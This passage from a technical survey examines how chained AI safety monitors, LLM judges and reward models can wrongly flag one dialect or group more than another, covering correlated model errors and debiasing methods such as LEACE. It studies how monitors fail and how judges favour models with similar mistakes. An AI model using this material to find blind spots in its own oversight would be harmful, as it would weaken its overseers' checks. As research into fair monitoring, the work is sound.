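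The first rule also applies when one tool checks many messages from the same person. Again assuming independent errors, half of group A's users and three-quarters of group B's would have had at least one wrong flag after 34 harmless messages. If the operator suspended accounts after three flags, it would wrongly suspend about 3% of group A's users and 15% of group B's, a fivefold difference, even though the error rates per message differ only twofold.

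### How fair stages can make an unfair chain

When a text must fail every stage to be blocked, the disparities at the stages multiply. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, derived this for hiring, where a company first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. For wrongful blocks, the equivalent is

ratio for the chain = ratio at stage 1 × ratio at stage 2 among the texts that stage 1 refers

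The chain's disparity ratio is the product of the two stages' ratios, whether or not their errors are independent, because the second ratio covers only texts that reach the second stage. Suppose the first stage wrongly refers 10% of group A's harmless texts and 16% of group B's, and the second wrongly blocks 5% of those referred texts in each group. The chain then wrongly blocks 0.5% of group A's harmless texts and 0.8% of group B's. The ratio between the groups is still 1.6, as it was after the first stage, because the second stage has the same error rate for both.

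Evaluators must also judge every stage against the same target. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who would be good at the job but has a poor résumé because nobody taught them to write one. An interview stage that treats people with good résumés equally can still screen out more good workers from one group. Similarly, a blocklist that detects its listed words without error will still send more harmless writing about one group to the next stage if that writing contains those words more often.

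*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example in which two groups have equal acceptance rates when everyone applies once but unequal rates when everyone applies twice. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of acceptance per application. In the second group, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, the share of the first group accepted at least once is 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%. In the second group, the chance is 100% for half the people and 1 − 0.5² = 75% for the other half, for an average of 87.5%.

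Dwork and Ilvento doubt that this particular difference is a real injustice, because every individual's chances have moved closer together. But at the low rates typical of monitors, chaining can move those chances apart. Suppose two monitors each wrongly flag 4% of harmless texts in both Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE). Every harmless SAE text has a 4% chance of being flagged by each monitor. A tenth of the harmless AAE texts contain features that raise this chance to 40%, and the rest are never flagged.

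| | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by one monitor | 4% | 4% |
| Blocked if either of the two can block | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Blocked if both must agree | 0.16% | 1.6% |

An audit of either monitor alone would find equal false-positive rates for AAE and SAE. The first rule slightly favors AAE, while the second wrongly blocks ten times as many AAE texts as SAE ones. Under both rules, the only AAE texts wrongly blocked are the tenth with the strongest dialect features.

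This is consistent with *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019), which proves that a chain is fair if every stage is fair among the cases that reach it. The example does not meet that condition, because the second monitor wrongly flags 4% of the SAE texts referred by the first monitor and 40% of the referred AAE texts. An auditor who tests the second stage on a general sample of texts will miss this difference.

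A chain can also be unfair because a later stage compares each case with the other cases it receives. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a process that puts people in one of several teams, with an equal chance of selection for each team, and then gives everyone in one particular team a score of 1 and everyone else 0. The selection is fair, and the scoring treats all members of a team alike, but two equally qualified people in different teams can get opposite scores. They prove that with only two such stages, the unfairness can be as large as the scale allows.

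A monitor with a review quota could produce a milder version of this. Suppose an operator batches messages by language and sends the ten highest-scoring messages in each batch to reviewers. In a batch with little abuse, most of the ten will be harmless, so harmless messages in that language are more likely to be reviewed, even if the monitor scores every message accurately.

### Whether the tools make the same mistakes

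The arithmetic for independent tools is useful only if real tools err independently, and several studies suggest that language models don't. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong about the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

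To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. The correlation was similar when the models had to choose the better of two answers, which is closer to the work of an LLM judge.

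*SynthAVE* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product descriptions, so the 21 together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using models from different companies reduces it somewhat but leaves most of it. This panel outperformed each of its members, unlike Kohli's.

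Such correlations affect the false-positive rate when a text is flagged only if two tools agree. If each tool wrongly flags a share p of harmless texts, and the correlation between their errors is φ, the share that both flag is p² + φ × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation of errors | Group A wrongly blocked | Group B wrongly blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 0.54% | 2.3 |
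| 0.39 | 0.80% | 1.66% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 2.0 |

A correlation of only 0.1 almost eliminates the doubling of the ratio. At Kohli's value, the second check also loses most of its benefit, because the chain wrongly blocks 0.8% of group A's harmless texts instead of 0.04%. For realistic pairs of language models, a ratio near 2 is therefore a better guess than 4 if the correlation is the same in both groups. The correlation differs in the dialect example above, where the monitors' errors are independent for SAE but have a correlation of 0.375 for AAE. This difference alone produces the tenfold disparity.

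Larger comparisons also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one leaderboard, pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. This measure is harder to apply to monitors because a monitor has only two possible verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. For a chain, the relevant measure is how often the monitors are wrong about the same text.

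Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same company and, even after accounting for that, when they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the trend, because good models would all be marked wrong on the same questions. If the trend is real, using more capable models at both stages of a chain will reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

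None of these studies broke errors down by demographic group. The closest evidence for oversight tools is the 9.5-fold excess of shared errors on HateCheck and the overlap between a blocklist and three guardrails on Stranisci and colleagues' web sentences. But content that really is abusive or sexual could explain part of both results.

### People whom every system fails

Switching services or appealing to a second tool doesn't help someone if every tool fails on their case. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

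The table applies this measure to figures from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared three commercial services on each dataset, all of which classify text as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | Wrong in all three: expected | Wrong in all three: actual | Actual ÷ expected |
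|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
| WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 22 |
| YELP | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% | 9 |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.44% | 4.3% | 3 |

On the first three datasets, both of the other services also misjudged about half or more of the texts that the most accurate service got wrong. Improvements to one service did little to reduce these shared failures. When Amazon's service became more accurate on WAIMAI, it correctly judged 78 texts that all three services had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that the other two already got wrong.

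Toups and colleagues also tested whether shared errors are more common for some groups, using 656 photographs of skin lesions and two models that classified them as malignant or benign. For the darkest skin tones, both models misclassified the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. For the lightest, the rate was 1.5 points lower than independence would predict. Two dermatologists who judged the same photographs shared even more errors overall, but about equally across skin tones. These results support the idea that the correlation of errors can differ by group, although they come from only two models and from images, not text.

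Bommasani and colleagues found less evidence of a group pattern when they trained separate models to predict employment, income and health insurance from US census records. The models often failed the same individuals, but their failures were hardly more concentrated in particular racial groups than chance would predict (the measure stayed near 1). Repeated failure can therefore affect some people severely without showing up in a comparison of groups.

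Sharing components has mixed effects on how much models' failures overlap. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records. But when Bommasani and colleagues built image classifiers, those based on a shared pretrained model had less overlap in their failures than those trained from scratch. Among classifiers built on a shared model, for both images and text, the overlap was greatest when the researchers left that model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Most embedding-based monitors work this way, so two monitors that use the same embedding may share more failures than two separately fine-tuned guardrails.

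Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each ranked the same job applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

### Stages that cancel out

A later stage can also undo an earlier disparity. In one of Bower and colleagues' hiring examples, 90 applicants come from a majority and 10 from a minority. The company interviews half of the minority applicants and a sixth of the majority, but is then only a third as likely to hire a minority interviewee as a majority one. On average it hires 2% of each group. A second stage that favors the minority can likewise offset a first stage that disadvantages it, but if only one or two minority candidates pass the first stage, the company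 can't hire more than that.

In oversight, a more careful second stage could cancel a disparity without favoring anyone. Suppose a first-stage probe flags 1,000 harmless messages from group A and 1,630 from group B, the extra 630 only because of their dialect. A second-stage language model that understands the dialect clears all 630 and wrongly blocks 50 of the other 1,000 in each group, so the final rates are equal. Group B's users would still have more of their messages examined, and if people did the reviewing, those users would lose more privacy and wait longer.

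Emelianov and colleagues show that a selection method can be fair in its final result but very unfair at an intermediate stage. Requiring fairness at every stage can make selection less precise, meaning that a smaller share of the people selected are suitable. In some of their tests, methods that only had to be fair at the end were up to 1.6 times as precise as those that had to be fair throughout.

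Chaining oversight tools can improve accuracy, as two examples discussed earlier show. Nagireddy and colleagues' second classifier removed more than half of the wrongful flags on replies to hate speech, and Kramár and colleagues' combination of a probe and a language model made fewer errors than either alone. But these results don't show how much chaining changes a demographic gap.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured a group gap across a whole chain of models, though the chain's task was to predict whether students would pass a course. One language model summarized patterns in the data and a second made a prediction. If that prediction disagreed with a conventional statistical model's, a third language model decided. The researchers secretly told some or all of the language models to favor female students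 in borderline cases, and measured how much this widened the gap between the predicted failure rates of male and female students.

The table gives the change in percentage points for a mathematics course. The middle column is the sum of the effects of biasing each of the three language models separately.

| Model | One biased model working alone | Chain: three separate effects added up | Chain: all three biased together |
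|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 38.7 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 29.6 | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that chains amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts holds for Gemini and perhaps GPT-5.4, but for the other three models the combined effect was smaller than the sum. In four of the five cases, the chain with every language model biased shifted the gap less than a single biased model working alone. The statistical model probably explains much of this, because its prediction was final whenever the language model agreed with it.

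The experiment is evidence that chaining tools can either amplify or cancel bias, depending on the model. It also suggests that a stage built differently can limit a bias that the other stages share. But the bias came from explicit instructions, the course had only 395 students, and the inputs were records about the students rather than texts. Biases that tools learn in training may combine differently.

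Correcting bias separately at every stage may not work better than correcting it at one. In *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022), combining corrections to the data, the training and the final predictions reduced group differences on average across four datasets. But some combinations did worse than a single correction, and some made predictions less accurate for one of the groups.

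### Loops over time

The chains described so far run in one direction, but an oversight tool can also affect the data that later tools learn from, which creates a loop. The evidence for such loops is mostly indirect. Studies of single tools support individual steps, but the effect of a full cycle is an inference.

Filtering training data could create a feedback loop. In Deas and colleagues' counts, the C4 blocklist reduced pages classified as AAE from 0.113% to 0.077% of the collection, about two-thirds of their original share. A language model trained on the filtered pages would probably predict AAE less well because it had less AAE to train on. If developers then used that model to select predictable text for the next collection, even less AAE would remain. Three successive filters, each with the same relative effect, would leave a little under a third of the original share. Reward training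 could add to the loss if chat models seldom write in AAE and their answers become part of later training data.

The loop occurs only if the filter changes, since running the same blocklist over the same pages again removes nothing more. Developers could also break the loop by collecting more AAE or by training the next filter on a better sample of it.

Disparities can also carry over when one model's labels are used to train another. FineWeb-Edu's filter learned from a language model's scores, and McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on GPT-4o's ratings. If the labeling model consistently scores one dialect too high, the new monitor can learn to do the same, because doing so fits the labels better. Random errors give it no such pattern to learn.

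A model trained this way can avoid many of its teacher's mistakes. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones. On test questions that the smaller model got wrong, but that the larger one could answer after training on correct labels, the larger model trained on the smaller one's labels still answered 72% correctly. Goel and colleagues didn't examine whether mistakes about a particular group are harder to avoid.

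Testing a tool with similar models can hide the errors that carry over. If a monitor wrongly flags a text and the model that provides the test labels makes the same mistake, the test counts the flag as correct. Goel and colleagues saw a similar effect when a Qwen model judged other models' answers. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

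The third loop comes from human review. Reviewers often see only the texts that a monitor flags. In the first worked example, they would see 640 texts from group A and could discover that 190 were wrongly flagged, but they would never see the 50 harmful texts that the monitor missed. If it missed 100 harmful texts in another group, the reviewers would only see a slightly shorter list. In a chain, a harmful text that the first stage fails to flag is also missing from the second stage's statistics, however accurate the second stage is.

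This kind of review can reduce the disparity in over-flagging but not the one in missed abuse. If reviewers correctly clear group B's harmless texts and the operator retrains the monitor on their decisions, over-flagging should decline. Missed abuse produces no such corrections. If the reviewers misread AAE as hostile, as some of Sap and colleagues' annotators may have done, their decisions will confirm the wrongful flags and train the monitor to repeat them.

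To measure what the monitor misses, the operator has to review some texts that it didn't flag. With 50 misses in one group and 100 in the other, misses make up only about 0.5% of the first group's unflagged texts and 1.1% of the second's. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take a random sample of roughly 4,500 unflagged texts from each group. Sampling more heavily from texts that scored just below the threshold would find more of the misses for the same effort, but the operator would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

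## Removing group information from an embedding

If group information in an embedding can raise one group's flag rate, an operator could try to remove that information before passing the embedding to the monitor. Researchers have developed methods for this since the mid-2010s, first for word vectors and later for embeddings of texts and images. These methods equalize distances or averages between groups, but doing so doesn't guarantee equal flag rates.

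### Projecting out a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a direction in word vectors that represents gender. They calculated the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", did the same for nine other pairs such as "woman" and "man", and took the main direction that the ten differences shared. If g is that direction, with length 1, the corrected vector for a word w is

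w − (w·g) g

They then rescaled the result to length 1. They corrected only words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and kept the gender information in words like "mother".

In an invented two-dimensional example, "he" is at (0.5, 0.3) and "she" is at (−0.5, 0.3). The difference between them is horizontal, so g = (1, 0), and the correction sets a word's first coordinate to zero. Ignoring the rescaling, four job words move as follows:

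| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| captain | (0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| mechanic | (0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |

"Nurse" starts at a distance of 0.32 from "she" and 0.95 from "he", and ends at 0.58 from both.

On real word vectors, the correction reduced stereotyped analogies such as "he is to doctor as she is to nurse". Crowdworkers judged 19% of the 150 top-scoring analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it. Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

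### What the projection leaves behind

In the two-dimensional example, the corrected words still fall into two groups. "Nurse" and "receptionist" have second coordinates of 0.5 or more, while "captain" and "mechanic" have 0.2 or less. A classifier could separate the two groups without using g.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that real word vectors behave the same way. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing, leaving out words like "mother", and used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 stereotyped words and tested it on 4,000 others. They ran both tests on Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors and on vectors from GN-GloVe, a method that trains new vectors with most gender information confined to one coordinate, which users can drop.

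| | Projection: before | Projection: after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier identifies gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that these methods mostly hide the bias. Projection changes how close "nurse" is to "she" but hardly changes how close it is to "receptionist". A résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could therefore still learn to reject applicants whose résumés contain stereotypically female words.

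These figures are for the most stereotyped words, so they overstate how much gender information remains in a typical word. Some of the clustering would also occur without gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both have male associations but would be close together anyway. Neither test measured decisions about people. The experiments do show that gender information remains and that an auditor who checks only the gender direction will miss it.

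### Repeated projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, projected out the direction it used, trained another classifier on the result, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. Clustering no longer separated the words by gender, and the accuracy of the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also fell to chance. But a small neural network still identified gender 85% of the time, so passing one nonlinear test does not guarantee passing another.

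Removing many directions can also remove useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection could protect about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds, while disturbing other relationships between words less. The projection removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the averages are (−0.35, 0.55) for the female-stereotyped words and (0.35, 0.15) for the male-stereotyped ones, so their difference is diagonal. Projecting it out leaves one number for each word: 0.32 for "nurse" and "mechanic", and 0.29 for "receptionist" and "captain". The two groups are now indistinguishable, which rarely happens with real data.

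### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works and found the smallest edit that achieves it. For two groups whose average embeddings differ by δ, their formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

μ is the average of all embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The simplified formula assumes that Σ has an inverse. The fraction measures how far a text's embedding lies from the overall average along the group difference. Its average is 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting δ times the fraction from each embedding makes the group averages equal.

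After this edit, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, such as always giving a 30% chance of membership. The proof relies on the usual loss functions being convex, which means that the average loss over many predictions is at least as high as the loss at the average prediction. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average embedding. If all groups have the same average embedding, the classifier can't do better than a constant.

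For linear monitors, LEACE is a good answer to Gonen and Goldberg's criticism. Before the function σ is applied, two groups' average scores differ by w·δ. LEACE sets δ to zero, so the two averages are equal whatever weights the monitor learns.

The guarantee had less effect on actual decisions. Belrose and colleagues embedded short biographies with BERT and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognized members of a profession. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, about four-fifths of its original size. An operator who retrains a monitor after erasure could see much of the disparity return.

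### Equal averages, unequal flags

Two groups' texts can have the same average score but exceed a monitor's threshold at very different rates. In an extreme case, 90% of group A's texts score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90% of group B's texts score −1 and the rest score 9. Both averages are zero, so the LEACE guarantee can hold, but a threshold of zero flags 90% of group A's texts and 10% of group B's.

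A more realistic cause is a difference in the spread of scores. Suppose that harmless texts from both groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, but group B's standard deviation is 17% larger. A threshold that flags 2% of group A's harmless texts then flags 4% of group B's, the same disparity as in the first worked example. A stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of group A's harmless texts flags about 0.42% of group B's. In *How AI Fails*, toxicity scores were more spread out for AAE posts than for SAE posts, so this is a plausible problem for dialect.

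Nonlinear monitors can use group information that LEACE leaves in place. If group A's embeddings are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0). But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. A monitor that multiplies activations, such as Oldfield and colleagues', could therefore identify the group perfectly.

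*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information remains in practice. The researchers used LEACE to erase facial attributes from four image embedding models, then trained new classifiers to recover them. On new images, linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. The figures may differ for text embeddings, but the neural network that recovered gender from word vectors suggests a similar weakness.

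When He and colleagues tested a linear classifier on the same images they had used to fit LEACE, its AUC was exactly 0.5. That result is mathematically guaranteed, so an operator who ran only this check would not learn whether the erasure works on new data or against other classifiers.

Researchers have tried to erase nonlinear information too. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, uses neural networks to find what to remove. But according to Belrose and colleagues, methods designed to defeat one type of nonlinear classifier have not worked well against other types. They suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose.

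### When base rates differ

LEACE equalizes averages over all of a group's texts, but the false-positive rate depends only on the harmless ones. Suppose that harmful texts score d higher than harmless ones on average in every group. A group's overall average is then its harmless average plus its base rate times d. If LEACE makes the overall averages of groups A and C equal, then

harmless average of A − harmless average of C = (base rate of C − base rate of A) × d

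In the earlier example, the base rates were 5% for group A and 10% for group C. If d is three standard deviations, group A's harmless texts must score 0.15 standard deviations higher on average than group C's. With normal distributions of equal spread, a threshold that flags 2% of group A's harmless texts flags 1.4% of group C's, and it misses 17% of group A's harmful texts and 21% of group C's. Erasure can therefore make a monitor's error rates unequal when they were equal before, much as enforcing demographic parity can.

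He and colleagues prove a general version of this. If base rates differ between groups but the groups' overall averages are equal, a linear score that is higher on average for harmful texts can't also have equal group averages among both the harmful texts and the harmless ones. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that gender may be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among those of nurses, so they also tried training each classifier on members of a single profession.

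The version of LEACE that He and colleagues propose equalizes group averages separately within each class, which for a monitor would mean among harmful texts and among harmless ones. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Ordinary LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for detecting the condition from 0.907 to 0.731, while the new version reduced it only to 0.865. Neither version stopped a neural network from detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Another published method, which subtracts the average group difference from each image's embedding, made tubes easier for a neural network to detect among these patients than they were in the original embeddings.

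For a monitor, ordinary LEACE may often be only slightly worse than the new version. The base rates of groups A and C differ by 5 percentage points, compared with 77 in the X-ray data, and the new version had almost no advantage on pairs of face attributes with differences of about 3 to 11 points. Ordinary LEACE could be much worse if the training labels are closely tied to dialect, as they may be when researchers collect tweets by searching for hate speech terms. But the new version needs harm labels, so if annotators mistook harmless AAE for abuse, it would equalize averages within the wrong classes.

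### Changing the text instead

An operator can also remove group cues from the text before embedding it, so neither linear nor nonlinear monitors receive them.

To counter the effect of names, Manchanda and Shivaswamy had a language model delete all names of people, places and organizations. Two copies of a story that differed only in those names then had identical embeddings. They tested the method on ten sets of three short texts: an original, a paraphrase with different names, and a text with a different meaning but the same names. With the names left in, the AUC for distinguishing paraphrases from the other texts ranged from 0.07 to 0.71 across 14 embedding models. After deletion, it was at least 0.94 for every model.

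The researchers had designed those texts so that names would mislead the models, and ten sets is very few. Their second, more natural test measured how well embedding similarity predicted human ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Deleting names raised the rank correlation for 13 of the 14 models, by up to 0.08. The four commercial models benefited least. Three gained at most 0.016, and one fell from 0.359 to 0.322.

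The method left pronouns in place, so it doesn't hide gender, and deleting pronouns too might not be enough. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a study that removed names and pronouns from biographies. The correlation between a classifier's gender gap in each profession and the share of women in that profession was still 0.71. In Ravfogel and colleagues' own experiment, the correlation was about 0.90 with the full text, and repeated projection reduced it to 0.43 without deleting any words.

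Deleting names can also remove information that a safety monitor needs. A request for someone's home address, for example, may be harmful because it names a private person. Running a language model on every message to delete the names would also use up much of the compute that an embedding-based monitor saves.

An operator could also add a sentence that tells the embedding model to disregard a cue, instead of deleting the cue. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tried this on 19 models. Each text named one of 48 occupations, and Uriot measured how often its embedding was closer to words for the gender stereotypically associated with the job. This share should be about 0.5 for an unbiased model, but it was between 0.94 and 0.98 for the eight highest-ranked models. After Uriot added "This person's gender is unknown", the reported shares for these eight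 were between 0.69 and 0.94, so the sentence reduced the bias in most of them but did not remove it from any.

In seven other models, all 48 occupations were closer to the female words after the sentence was added, which Uriot describes as overcompensation. The sentence probably didn't cause this in four of them. Their original share was 0.38, or 18 out of 48, and the list contains 18 stereotypically female occupations, so they would have had the same share if every occupation had been closer to the female words from the start. Rakivnenko and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2.

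Adding a neutral sentence to a test of wealth and ethnicity seems to have made the results worse. In five of the eight highest-ranked models, the measure rose to 1.0 from between 0.59 and 0.76. Uriot interprets this to mean that the embeddings for every ethnic group moved closer to words for poverty. The models correctly embedded statements such as "This person is a woman", but had trouble with statements that something is unknown. Adding a sentence about a group to every message could therefore introduce the association that an operator wants to remove.

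### Why dialect is harder to remove than a name

Dialect is harder to remove from a text than a name because it is spread throughout the text. AAE, which Elle's classifiers could detect in hidden states, differs from SAE in grammar, spelling and vocabulary, so a classifier that can't use one of these differences may use another.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested repeated projection on dialect, using tweets in AAE and SAE labeled happy or sad based on their emojis. The two dialects and the two moods were equally common overall, but the researchers varied the share of happy tweets that were in AAE. The gap in the table is the difference between dialects in how often the classifier correctly identified a tweet's mood.

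| Happy tweets in AAE | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In the last row, erasure removed two-thirds of the gap but lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Part of this loss is probably harmless. Accuracy before erasure rose with the imbalance, which suggests that the test tweets had the same mix as the training tweets. If so, a classifier could have been right 80% of the time by calling all AAE tweets happy and all SAE tweets sad. But the final accuracy of 67% is well below the 75% in the balanced case, so erasure seems to have removed information about mood as well as dialect.

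The first row is more useful for judging what erasure can achieve. Dialect did not predict mood in that experiment, yet the classifier still had a gap of 0.19, and erasure barely reduced it. The classifier may have been less able to interpret one dialect than the other, and removing dialect information can't correct that. A monitor that misclassifies harmless AAE as hostile could have the same problem.

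Dialect also carries meaning that a monitor needs. In AAE, "he be carrying a gun" means that he regularly carries one, while "he carrying a gun" usually means that he has one now. Erasing this difference could hide an immediate danger. A monitor also needs the dialect to recognize that "I saw his ass yesterday" is harmless. Having a language model rewrite every message in SAE would remove many of the dialect's features, but the operator would then depend on that model to preserve the meaning. The dialect rewrites in Malik and colleagues' test did not always preserve it.

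## Correcting judges, reward models and thresholds

An operator who can't remove group cues from a text can still change the tool that evaluates it, for example by giving a judge different instructions, retraining a reward model or moving the threshold at which a monitor flags a text. Most tests of these remedies used small models, and many measured success with the same kind of cue used to design the correction.

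### Instructions and a second reader

Telling a model to ignore dialect takes almost no effort. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, tried this on three small models with 15 sentences in both SAE and AAE, such as "I'm just trying to get by" and "I'm just tryna get by". The models answered eight prompts about each writer, including whether to trust the person with an important task. One prompt told the model to consider the content and not the dialect. A chain-of-thought prompt had it reason about whether its judgment came from what the person said or how they said it. The researchers also tried a chain in which one model wrote an answer, another looked for stereotyped or unsupported inferences, and a third revised the answer.

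A separate language model scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table gives the average score for AAE minus the average for SAE.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to ignore dialect | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Critic and reviser | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Each average covers 120 answers, and the scores vary widely. The difference between two rows has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 for Claude and Llama, based on the reported standard deviations. Claude's improvements are much larger than chance would explain, but Llama's changes in both directions are less certain. Llama's trust decisions suggest that reasoning made its bias worse. Without any correction, it trusted 11 of the 15 SAE writers and 7 of the AAE writers. When it reasoned step by step, it trusted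 14 SAE writers and 2 AAE writers.

Some of Claude's improvement came from refusing to answer. Refusing is sensible when a prompt asks a model to call a stranger lazy or brilliant, but a judge that has to score an answer can't refuse. The low scores for the critic and reviser are also hard to interpret, because the critic removed the kind of wording that the scoring model detects. None of the eight prompts asked a model to grade an answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about judges.

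Other results suggest that instructions are unreliable. Adding a definition of hate speech left most of the gap for women in place. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested a method that asks a model to reconsider its answer, and measured how strongly the model's existing biases carried over into its prompted answers. With this method, Llama 3 8B's biases carried over less strongly for nationality and physical appearance, just as strongly for age, religion and socioeconomic status, and more strongly for sexual orientation.

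Simple anti-bias prompts that work in simplified tests can also fail in realistic ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and hiring limits to prompts about job candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, despite the anti-bias prompts. Editing the models' activations, a method related to the erasure methods, kept the differences below 2.5% in all the realistic settings tested, even though the researchers found the race and gender directions with simple synthetic data.

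### Fairness constraints in reward training

Developers can also build a limit on group differences into the training of a reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × (group gap beyond the allowed tolerance)

Training raises the penalty weight λ while the gap between groups exceeds the tolerance, so the reward model can't keep lowering its loss by serving one group better. Suppose the model assigns an average probability of 0.70 to the answers people preferred in one group and 0.62 in another. The gap is 0.08, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the penalty is 0.03λ. Choi and colleagues call this constraint demographic parity, but it is closer to equal accuracy than to equal flag rates.

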